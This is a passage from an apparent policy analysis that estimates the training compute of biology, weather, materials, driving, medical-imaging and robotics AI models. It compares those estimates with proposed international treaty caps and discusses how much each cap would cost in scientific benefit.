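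6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The true total is probably slightly higher, because the formula leaves out attention and Evo 2 processes up to a million letters at once. NVIDIA supplied 2,000 H100s for the project. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need just over a month to do this much computation. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, a site that size is too small for satellites to detect reliably, so inspectors would have to rely on the cloud provider's records.

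One main use of Evo 2 is to predict which mutations are harmful. The model gives a lower probability to DNA sequences that evolution would be unlikely to preserve, so a sharp drop after a mutation suggests that the mutation is harmful. Brixi and colleagues found that this works without further training, even for mutations outside genes, and that a small classifier using Evo 2's output gave the best results so far on unexplained variants of the breast-cancer gene BRCA1. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, describes later work on Alzheimer's risk and livestock genetics. It also reports that researchers designed 285 complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, 16 of which produced working viruses. Such viruses might eventually help to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

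Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow work like this with the existing Evo 2. Designing the viruses required further training on thousands of related genomes, each about 5,400 letters long. Even a hundred passes over ten thousand such genomes would take about 10^21 FLOP, low enough to need no permission. Miotti's 2023 treaty would outlaw even existing copies of Evo 2, which people have downloaded more than 88,000 times from one site alone.

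The treaty would mainly block Evo 2's successors. Some of that loss would be avoidable. With the same data, the developers could have trained a model of just under 18 billion parameters within the cap. The project's code repository, *Evo 2*, includes a later 20-billion-parameter version and describes its performance as equal to that of the 40-billion version. If a developer could train such a model from scratch on slightly less data, the cap would reduce performance very little. If the smaller model can match the larger one only by learning from it, someone would first have to train the larger one, which would exceed the cap.

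The 7-billion-parameter version, which would be legal with approval, is a less attractive substitute. Brixi and colleagues found it less sensitive to damage in two types of small RNA molecule and worse at predicting how quickly RNA decays. Users seem to notice the difference, since on one hosting service they have sent the 40-billion-parameter version about three times as many requests.

### Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models

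A handful of well-known models might not be typical of the field. For a broader survey published in 2026, Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers for biology models released since September 2024 and got about 34,000 results. It used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest. This left 1,196 models, nearly half of them for protein engineering or small-molecule design. Researchers checked 72 important models by hand.

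The training compute that developers reported ranged from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs used about a hundredth as much compute as those of frontier models. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, so their training compute was probably far below the lowest cap.

This evidence has two gaps. Only a small subset of the 1,196 models have compute figures, partly because Epoch AI set its software to record a figure only if the paper stated one. An earlier version of the database, which involved more manual work, had estimates for 163 of 361 models. The survey also covers little of what drug companies build in-house. These companies have money and private data, so they are the most likely to have an unpublished model above 10^24 FLOP, though the survey contains no evidence that one exists.

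About one in five of the models is a fine-tuned version of another model. ESM-2 is the base for 58 of them, far more than any other. It would have needed approval under the proposed caps but would not have been banned. If a cap did block the next widely used base model, it would also affect dozens of smaller tools that are themselves legal.

### Whether data or compute is the tighter limit

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of good data holds biology models back more than a shortage of compute. If so, even a fairly low cap would have little effect on these models, because developers couldn't make good use of much more compute. This conclusion is Epoch AI's judgement and wasn't tested directly in its survey, but the figures it is based on are easy to find.

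Protein structure predictors have to learn from known structures. The main public archive, the Protein Data Bank, held 213,000 of them when Epoch AI counted in early 2024, and it was growing by only 6.5% a year because each structure takes slow laboratory work. Protein language models can learn from sequences, which laboratories mostly infer from DNA and can collect in bulk. The same count found about 7 billion of these. Predictors therefore run out of training data much sooner, which helps to explain why the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised predictors, a gap that Epoch AI measured in its earlier database. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that measured RNA structures are orders of magnitude scarcer than protein structures.

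ESMC is a good test of Epoch AI's conclusion because Biohub increased data and compute together. ESM-2 had stopped improving much with size. In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a lecture on Biohub's work, Yoo attributes this to ESM-2's small dataset of about 50 million sequences. Biohub trained ESMC on 2.8 billion, about 56 times as many, and performance again improved with size.

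Biohub measured this by testing how well the model predicts which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. For a protein with 200 amino acids, researchers take the 200 contacts that the model's internal signals indicate most strongly and check how many are real. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that this score rose steadily with each multiplication of training compute, up to the largest model, with no sign of diminishing returns. Yoo shows that ESMFold2 also predicts structures more accurately when the ESM Cambrian (ESMC) model it builds on gets more training.

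Epoch AI is right about ESM-2, but its conclusion is less certain for protein language models in general. A shortage of data limited these models, and extra compute helped again once researchers collected more. A model trained with ten times ESMC's compute would use 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed a cap of 10^24, and Biohub's results suggest that it would be better than ESMC.

It's harder to say how much better it would be at anything a patient would notice. ESMFold2 used several times more compute than AlphaFold 3, if ESMC's compute is included. Yet the two are equally accurate on single proteins when both can look up related sequences, according to *Biological Molecules as Language*, and AlphaFold 3 is slightly better on proteins bound to DNA. The extra compute seems to have helped in other ways. ESMFold2 is still fairly accurate without related sequences, and skipping the lookup makes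 it about ten times faster. Biohub also reports that it matches or beats AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, which often have no useful related sequences. About a quarter of new drug approvals in the United States are antibody-based, so this is a valuable improvement.

Some of the improvement on antibodies comes from inference compute, which a cap on training compute alone wouldn't limit. Biohub's *ESMFold2* model card says that using more computation for each prediction can improve accuracy dramatically.

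### When biology models would reach the higher caps

In Epoch AI's earlier database, training compute for the four largest protein and DNA language models at any time has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 (plausible range 2.0 to 6.0). For specialised predictors, the rate is 2.2-fold, but the range of 1.1 to 7.4 is too wide to be much use. These rates can be applied to Evo 2 (February 2025) and AlphaFold 3 (May 2024).

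| Starting model | Growth per year | Reaches 10^25 FLOP | Reaches 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 6.0-fold | end of 2025 | mid-2028 |
| Evo 2 | 3.7-fold | spring 2026 | autumn 2029 |
| Evo 2 | 2.0-fold | spring 2027 | end of 2033 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2.2-fold | early 2031 | about 2037 |

The fastest projection already looks wrong, because Epoch AI's survey, which ran until about February 2026, found nothing much larger than 10^24 FLOP. The middle projection may also be too fast. From xTrimoPGLM in mid-2023 to Evo 2 in early 2025, the record for training compute rose only 3.7-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the largest biology model would cross 10^25 around the start of 2027 and 10^27 in late 2032.

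ESMC used only a tenth of Evo 2's compute, but its May 2026 release is weak evidence about recent growth. One of its developers told Benchling's *Behind the Model* that the team had built it about a year and a half earlier. A single project can also shift any trend based on so few models. For example, the first Evo used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula, and Evo 2 used roughly 180 times as much.

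Growth in training compute has already slowed once. Epoch AI's first study of the field found that compute had risen 8- to 10-fold a year over about six years. But Villalobos and Atanasov, who expanded the database in 2025, found that most of this rise came before the end of 2021.

Training costs are one reason to expect a further slowdown. Universities build most biology models, and Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run in the high millions of dollars, several times MIRI's favourable estimate. At that rate, a 10^27 FLOP run would cost several billion. Only a few companies and governments could pay for it, and they would need to expect a very large return.

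Data is the other reason, and it matters much more at 10^27 FLOP than at 10^25. According to Epoch AI, a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens. Evo 2's dataset has 8.8 trillion, so a DNA model could reach 10^25 FLOP with existing data. Under the usual scaling rules for text, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a model at 10^27 FLOP would need about 100 trillion. The largest DNA archive grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023. If Evo 2's dataset grew at the same rate, it would reach 100 trillion tokens in about nine years.

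Protein models have less room to grow before they run out of new data. If the average sequence is about 250 amino acids long, all 7 billion known sequences contain under 2 trillion tokens. By the rule for text, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have to train on each sequence about six times, and a model trained with 10^27 FLOP nearly sixty times. ESMC probably trained on its own data about nine times and still improved, so 10^25 seems feasible, but sixty passes would probably be mostly wasted. The rule may not hold for proteins or DNA, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change these conclusions.

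Biohub, the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and other partners have committed nearly $2 billion to easing the shortage of biological data for AI by collecting more. If they succeed, compute will matter more, and a fixed cap at 10^25 could begin to block useful models by the end of the decade. Biology models seem unlikely to reach a cap at 10^27 before the 2030s.

### The models behind rentosertib

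Few drugs that came from generative AI have got far enough in trials for anyone to know how much compute a successful medicine needs. The most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, began a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. In an earlier 71-patient trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

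Insilico used one AI system to rank the proteins that might drive the disease. The system picked TNIK, an enzyme that no approved drug for the disease targets. A second system, containing a few dozen generative models, proposed molecules to block TNIK. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them before Insilico chose its drug candidate in early 2021.

Insilico hasn't published the training compute of these models, but it can be estimated from the size of chemical databases. ChEMBL, a public database that developers often use to train such models, has about 2.5 million compounds. Each takes about 50 characters to write as text, for a total of 125 million tokens. Training a model with 100 million parameters, large for chemistry at the time, on a hundred passes through this data would take about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Forty such models would take 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a three-thousandth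 of the lowest cap and needs no permission under any of the proposals.

Even if this estimate were a thousand times too low, the models would still fall under a 10^24 cap. To reach the cap, Insilico would have had to run more than 600 Nvidia V100 chips continuously for a year, which is very unlikely for a start-up training chemistry models in 2020.

Rentosertib is only one small-molecule drug, so it is limited evidence about drug design in general. Designing antibodies seems to benefit from much larger models, such as ESMC, and future drugs may depend on general-purpose assistants that plan experiments and run specialised tools. But even a much better model could have shortened only the part of rentosertib's development before the molecule was chosen. Most of the more than five years between that choice and the start of the Phase 3 trial went on safety studies and earlier trials in people.

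## Weather, climate and materials models

None of the weather, climate and materials models below is likely to have used more than about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixteenth of the lowest proposed cap. But several, including one that European forecasters use every day, probably used more than 10^22 FLOP, so training them would require approval under Scher and colleagues' proposal.

### How AI forecasts the weather

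A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. A supercomputer then solves the equations of physics to calculate how that state will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs the two systems that researchers usually use as benchmarks. HRES makes a single detailed forecast, and ENS makes 50 slightly different ones to show the range of possible outcomes.

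AI weather models learn from past weather. Most of them train on ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of global weather, which combines old observations with a physics model. The AI model receives the weather at one moment and learns to predict it six or twelve hours later. To forecast 10 or 15 days ahead, developers feed each prediction back into the model to get the next one.

### GraphCast's compute, timed and counted

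GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was one of the first AI models to beat HRES. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, report training its 36.7 million parameters for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation:

32 × (275 × 10^12) × (2.4 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, counted the operations instead. They analysed GraphCast's public code and found that one forward pass takes 2.97 × 10^13 FLOP. The main training run had 300,000 steps with 32 examples each, and including the backward passes triples the total:

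3 × (2.97 × 10^13) × 32 × 300,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP

GraphCast's second training stage increased the number of consecutive forecast steps from 2 to 12, with 1,000 training updates at each length. This took as much compute as 77,000 single-step updates, or another 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The timed estimate is eight times too high because the chips reached only about 5% of their peak speed. GraphCast is a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh, and its chips spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory. For models of this kind, an estimate that multiplies chip time by normal utilisation is closer to an upper limit.

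The usual formula, which multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training examples, is much further off. It gives 2 × 10^15 FLOP for GraphCast, which is too low by a factor of half a million. GraphCast uses the same weights all over the globe, so it applies each one about 400,000 times in a single forward pass.

### Later weather and climate models

Most developers publish only the chips they used and the training time, so the estimates below, except the one for GraphCast, assume 40% utilisation. The last column gives an upper limit, which assumes the chips ran at peak speed throughout.

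| Model | Reported training | Estimated FLOP | FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonny-ENS (2026) | 2.7 days on one A40 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 3.5 × 10^19 |
| U-Cast (2026) | 11.8 days on one H200 | 4 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| GraphCast (2022) | 32 TPU v4, 4 weeks | 1.1 × 10^21 (counted) | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| GenCast (2023) | 160 TPU v5 days | 2.5 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^21 |
| First AIFS (2024) | 64 A100s, 1 week | 5 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
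| Aurora (2024) | 32 A100s, 2.5 weeks | 6 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| AIFS-CRPS (2024) | 896 H100-days | 3 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^22 |
| NeuralGCM, finest version (2023) | 256 TPU v4, 3 weeks | 5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| FGN (2025) | 4 × 490 TPU-days | 3–6 × 10^22 | up to 1.6 × 10^23 |

AIFS is ECMWF's system, and Aurora is Microsoft's. *AIFS* (2024) describes the first version of AIFS, and AIFS-CRPS is the research model behind the ensemble version that ECMWF now runs. The figure for NeuralGCM comes from *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023). NeuralGCM combines a neural network with a conventional solver for the equations of air flow, so its chips probably ran well below 40% of peak.

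The training compute of FGN, another Google DeepMind model, is easy to undercount because FGN combines the forecasts of four separately trained models. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports 490 TPU-days for each of the four, but the comparisons in *U-Cast* (2026) and *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) count the 490 days only once. Aguirre would add the four runs together, while Scher and colleagues would treat them separately, at roughly 10^22 FLOP each, which is right at their threshold for approval.

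Google's newest system, WeatherNext 3, came out in September 2026. It would exceed the lowest cap only if its training used at least 16 times as much compute as FGN's.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Researchers test a weather model on many targets, each a combination of one variable (such as temperature), one height and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). They usually score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which measures how far the distribution of forecasts is from what happened. It penalises both wrong and overconfident forecasts, and a lower score is better.

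| Model | Compared with | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | HRES | 1,380 targets, up to 10 days | smaller error on 90.3% |
| GenCast | ENS | 1,320 targets, up to 15 days | better on 97.2% |
| FGN | GenCast | up to 15 days | better on 99.9%, by 6.5% on average |
| AIFS | ECMWF's physics model | most variables, up to 15 days | errors 5–15% smaller |
| Sonny-ENS | ENS | 570 targets, up to 15 days | better on 96% |

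GraphCast's targets covered temperature, wind, humidity, air pressure at sea level and geopotential, which describes the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. Most of its failures were in the stratosphere. It tends to blur its forecasts at longer lead times, which reduces the average error but makes individual weather systems less distinct. To check whether this explained its advantage, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts as favourably as possible, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88% of targets.

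The improvements extend to dangerous weather. Alet and colleagues found that FGN predicts tropical cyclone tracks about as accurately three days ahead as GenCast does two days ahead. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS predicted cyclone tracks substantially better than the physics model, and that its rainfall forecasts provided up to an extra day of warning. But AIFS underestimated cyclone intensity, and its grid spacing is 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics model.

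Cheon trained Sonny-ENS in less than three days of chip time, but its grid is much coarser than FGN's, and FGN's CRPS is 6.3% lower. The published scores also slightly overstate how well Sonny-ENS would perform in real use, because its forecasts start from ERA5, which isn't available in real time. A model with good average scores can still forecast a particular event poorly. For the record heatwave in England in July 2022, Cheon found that ENS had a lower CRPS over the last five days than both Sonny-ENS and FGN.

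### Which models are in daily use

ECMWF began running a single-forecast version of AIFS in February 2025 and added a 51-member ensemble that July. It upgraded both in May 2026 and, on the same day, stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Aurora and two other outside models. The ensemble now runs four times a day and forecasts 15 days ahead. ECMWF is also testing AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, as Snell (2026) describes in *AIFS-SUBS*. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Maps and Gemini among the products that use the model's forecasts.

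AIFS still depends on the physics system, which provides the analysis that each forecast starts from. When ECMWF prepared to upgrade that system in 2026, the old AIFS's surface temperature errors were up to 20% larger with the new analysis, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. Training AIFS further on data from the new system removed nearly all of the increase.

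A weather service under the treaty would therefore need to keep adjusting its models, and it could mostly do so. The ensemble's further training took 7,900 steps, compared with 300,000 in the original run. Even if each further step used ten times as much compute as an original one, the total would be about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which would not require permission. Training a new AIFS from scratch would probably require approval, unless its chips ran below about 13% of peak speed. ECMWF could avoid an inspection by counting operations accurately.

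Climate models have to simulate decades instead of days. NeuralGCM needs little compute to do this. A version with a grid spacing of about 1.4 degrees simulates roughly 190 years per day on a single TPU core. Given observed sea temperatures, it reproduces the past few decades of climate fairly well. But its developers found that it doesn't extrapolate reliably to a much warmer world. There are no observations of such a world to train on, and more training compute wouldn't provide them.

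### Materials and chemistry models

Materials scientists want to know which arrangements of atoms are stable and what properties they have. They usually calculate this with density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to quantum mechanics that can take hours for one structure. An AI model trained on many DFT results can give a similar answer in a fraction of a second.

Google DeepMind's GNoME uses this speed to search for new crystals. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues had it pick out promising structures, checked them with DFT and retrained it on the results. Microsoft's MatterGen starts from a requested property, such as stiffness, and generates a crystal to match. Meta's UMA predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on each one, so chemists can use it to simulate molecules, catalysts and crystals.

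UMA is probably the largest of the three in training compute. According to Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, its medium version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. Meta's training data contains about 30 billion atoms. Like GraphCast, the network reuses its weights, here for each pair of neighbouring atoms. If it used each active weight 100 times per atom, one pass through the data would take:

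6 × (50 × 10^6) × (30 × 10^9) × 100 ≈ 9 × 10^20 FLOP

A few passes over the training data would take several times 10^21 FLOP. The number of passes is a guess, but even if the total were ten times higher, UMA would still be well below 10^24 FLOP. MatterGen was trained on only about 600,000 crystals with at most 20 atoms each, so its training probably took far less compute.

### Predicted materials and real ones

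Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and judged about 380,000 of them the most stable. "Stable" here means that, in a calculation at absolute zero, the crystal wouldn't break down into other known materials. The calculation doesn't show whether the crystal can be made or is worth making. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, which seemed to show that many more predicted materials could be made. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray evidence and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Their main objection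 was that the predictions gave every element its own fixed positions, whereas in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence of compounds on GNoME's list that were new, credible and useful at once. Many of the listed compounds were slight variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements.

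There has been a similar, smaller dispute over MatterGen. Its developers had a laboratory make one of its designs, a tantalum chromium oxide, and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target. Juelsholt (2025) argued that chemists had reported the same compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

AI models already propose far more crystals than laboratories can make and check. A compute cap wouldn't reduce laboratory capacity, which seems to limit materials discovery much more than training compute does. Models like UMA are a partial exception, because a chemist can use a faster simulation directly without making anything new.

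### Why these models are small

Physical-science models have few parameters partly because the same physical laws apply everywhere. A weather model can use the same weights for the air over Kenya and Canada, and an atomic model can use the same weights for every carbon atom. Their inputs are also compact. An atomic model, for example, needs little more than the type and position of each atom.

Developers of atomic models can build in symmetries as well. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so they often design the network to give the same energy for every orientation. Otherwise the model would have to learn this from many rotated examples.

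Built-in physics matters less for weather. Subramanian and colleagues trained a fairly standard transformer with 204 million parameters and few features specific to weather. It roughly matched GraphCast using 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about a thirteenth of GraphCast's compute.

The more important limit on weather models is data. The part of ERA5 that Subramanian and colleagues used has about 350,000 hourly snapshots with 74 million numbers each, or about 26 trillion numbers in total. Most of them add little information because the weather changes little from one hour to the next. Protein models face a similar shortage of data.

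Subramanian and colleagues trained models of many sizes with up to 6 × 10^19 FLOP and found that the error fell predictably as compute rose. They extrapolated the trend to 3 × 10^20 and 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP and trained a model at each level, but both did worse than predicted. The larger one had gone through the data about 14 times and was starting to memorise it, and stronger measures against memorisation didn't bring it up to the predicted performance.

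This isn't a hard limit, since FGN used more than ten times as much compute as GenCast and clearly improved on it. But part of the improvement came from combining four models, and Alet and colleagues had to adjust FGN's training to control memorisation as they made the model larger.

### Simulations used to make training data

Materials models can get more data, because scientists can always run more DFT calculations. The cost moves from training to simulation. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset, one of those used for UMA, contains over 100 million DFT calculations and took about 6 billion hours on single processor cores. If each core did 10 billion useful operations per second, the total was:

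(6 × 10^9) × 3,600 × (10 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is probably at least twenty times as much as UMA's training, and about a fifth of the lowest cap.

Scher and colleagues probably wouldn't count the compute used for these simulations, because the simulations only produce data and don't optimise parameters. GNoME is harder to classify because it alternates between training and DFT, using the results of each round of simulations in the next round of training. That resembles self-play, which the treaty draft counts, so an inspector could argue that GNoME's simulations should count too.

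Aguirre's broader rule would count both and add the compute for ERA5's physics simulations to the total for every weather model trained on ERA5. At his cap of 10^27 FLOP, this makes no practical difference. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, however, training on a few large simulated datasets could make a small chemistry model illegal. Banning such a model would not improve safety, because simulating molecules more accurately doesn't make a model more general or autonomous.

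### Whether the margin will shrink

At the upper estimate for FGN, the largest of these models used 1/16 of the training compute allowed by a cap of 10^24, 1/160 of that allowed by 10^25 and 1/16,000 of that allowed by 10^27. Even if FGN's chips had run at peak speed throughout, it would have used only a sixth of the compute allowed by the lowest cap. A cap of 10^23 would probably still allow FGN and NeuralGCM, but only narrowly.

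Training compute rose 30- to 60-fold from GraphCast in late 2022 to FGN in mid-2025, or about four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest weather model would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2027 or early 2028. But NeuralGCM may have used as much compute in 2023 as FGN did in 2025, in which case the maximum has hardly risen since 2023. Sonny-ENS and U-Cast suggest that developers can now get good forecasts with much less compute.

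Finer grids are the most likely reason for training compute to rise. Matching the 9-kilometre grid of ECMWF's physics model would give AIFS about 12 times as many points as it has now. If training compute rose in proportion, AIFS would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A 1-kilometre grid would have nearly a thousand times as many points as the current one and could take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exceed both of the lower caps. In practice, developers avoid much of this increase by doing most of the training on a coarse grid. *U-Cast* reports that going from a 1-degree to a quarter-degree grid, which has 16 times as many points, multiplied total chip time by only 1.4 for GenCast and 3.5 for AIFS-CRPS.

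New data could also make larger models worthwhile. ERA5's successor, ERA6, will cover more than 75 years, and ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives late 2027 for its first release. But less than doubling the years of similar data won't change much. Raw observations from satellites, aircraft and weather stations are more promising. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental model that forecasts from them without an analysis.

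*AERIS* (Hatanpää et al., 2025) reports running a weather model with up to 80 billion parameters on an American supercomputer at about 10^19 FLOP per second. This speed comes from a benchmark, but a training run at the same speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

For materials models, data would again be the main expense. If the usual scaling rule for language models also held for materials models, a model with 100 times UMA's compute would need about ten times as much data. Producing ten times the Open Molecules dataset would take nearly 7 million processor cores running for a year. A large company or a government could do that, but UMA's successors seem unlikely to reach even the lowest cap by accident.

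## Self-driving, robotics and medical imaging models

Companies build most driving and robot models and many medical imaging models, and they often don't disclose training details. In many cases, the two standard methods can still give an upper limit on training compute, sometimes from the size of the computing cluster alone. If a developer discloses only the parameter count, an analyst can calculate how much data the model would have needed to reach a cap and consider whether anyone has that much.

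These methods put published driving planners and pathology models well below 10^24 FLOP. They don't establish whether Tesla's models, or robot models that start from a large general model such as Google's Gemini, also fall below that level.

### Driving models

Driving software has to perceive the road, predict what other road users will do and plan a path. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied prediction and planning at Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. They trained 84 models from scratch, the largest with 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model receives five seconds of data on positions, speeds, road layout and traffic lights, and predicts how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds.

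The data makes 541 million overlapping examples of 849 tokens each. For one pass through all of it, the largest model would need:

6 × (118 × 10^6) × (541 × 10^6) × 849 ≈ 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP

This estimate is somewhat too high, because one half of the network mainly processes the scene and the other half mainly processes the predicted movements, so no token uses every parameter. Waymo's later fine-tuning runs imply a similar figure. Each used 10^15 FLOP, a thousandth of the smallest model's original training compute. The smallest original run therefore used about 10^18 FLOP, and the compute budgets spanned a little over two orders of magnitude, so the largest run was probably about a three-thousandth of the lowest proposed cap. If an inspector counted all 84 models as one search, the total would still be under 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

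Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether the larger models drove better by having them drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among recorded and simulated traffic. A model failed if it caused a collision, or if it travelled much more or much less of the route than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as training compute rose. But the study did not cover perception, and its models are not the software in Waymo's cars. The total training compute for that software is unknown.

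Wayve, a British company, has published details of GAIA-1, a 2023 model that generates realistic driving video. Wayve trained the model's two largest parts for 15 days each, one on 64 Nvidia A100s and the other on 32. Assuming 40% utilisation, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is over the threshold for approval in Scher and colleagues' treaty but far below the level at which it bans training. GAIA-1 doesn't steer a car, so it is weak evidence of how much compute Wayve uses to train its driving software.

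Tesla told shareholders that it had about 50,000 H100s at its Texas factory by the end of 2024, and that they had helped to produce version 13 of its driver-assistance software. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours, 10^25 in six days and 10^27 in 19 months. A run above 10^27 FLOP on that cluster is therefore very unlikely. Whether version 13 exceeded the caps of 10^24 or 10^25 depends on how many of the chips Tesla used to train it and for how long.

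### Medical imaging models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue on glass slides. A scan of one slide can contain billions of pixels, so developers cut it into small tiles. Prov-GigaPath, which Microsoft and the American hospital network Providence released in 2024, was trained on 1.3 billion tiles from 171,189 slides. In tests on 26 tasks, such as identifying a cancer's subtype or predicting a mutation from the tissue's appearance, it did better than earlier models on 25.

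The network that reads the tiles has about 1.1 billion parameters. It trains without a doctor's labels, by comparing several overlapping views of the same tile. Allowing a generous 1,000 tokens per tile for all these views, one pass through the data takes:

6 × (1.1 × 10^9) × (1.3 × 10^9) × 1,000 ≈ 9 × 10^21 FLOP

The developers would have needed more than a hundred passes to reach 10^24.

In radiology, the best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which software first scored each mammogram's risk. With the software, two radiologists read only the highest-risk mammograms, and one read the rest. In results published in 2023, screening with software found 244 cancers, compared with 203 for ordinary screening, and radiologists did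 44% fewer readings.

The training compute of that software is unknown, but a rough limit is possible. Training a network of 100 million parameters on ten million mammograms, each divided into 10,000 patches, for ten passes would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The true figure could be a thousand times higher and still be legal under the lowest cap. The compute used by image models in general also suggests that the software would be legal. Epoch AI found that the largest vision models used about as much training compute as the largest language models until 2020, but have used less since.

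This applies to models that only analyze images. A system that also drafts the radiologist's report usually contains a language model, so its total training compute depends on whether the compute used to train the language model is included.

### Robot models

Robots in commercial use mostly do simple jobs. Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots task by task in *Where Autonomy Works* and found commercial use mainly in warehouse picking, delivery and inspection, where purpose-built systems work well. Roboticists they interviewed put the reliability of warehouse deployments above 99%. These robots don't depend on a large general model, so a cap that blocked such models would not affect them.

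But for harder tasks such as folding laundry or fitting cables, every leading company now starts from a pretrained model. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind build on vision-language models, which are general models trained on images and text. 1X starts from a model that generates video, Skild AI from one trained in large-scale simulation, and Generalist AI from one trained on recordings of real robot work.

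The best evidence for pretraining in Rivière and Denain's review comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which fine-tuned one pretrained robot model for many tasks and compared it with models that had each learned a single task. Over 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model matched or outperformed the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

Robot models are still small. Most of the leading ones have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. A model with 14 billion parameters would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP. A robot with three cameras, each taking five pictures a second at 256 tokens per picture, produces 3,840 tokens a second. At that rate, 12 trillion tokens is nearly a century of continuous footage. Most of these models would therefore probably stay below the lowest cap if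 trained on robot data alone, though large fleets of robots could collect 12 trillion tokens.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and its base model

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, and its success rate was 30–100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the robot closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from 0% on both tasks.

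In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked, so the result shows that the job is feasible but not that the robot is ready to replace a worker.

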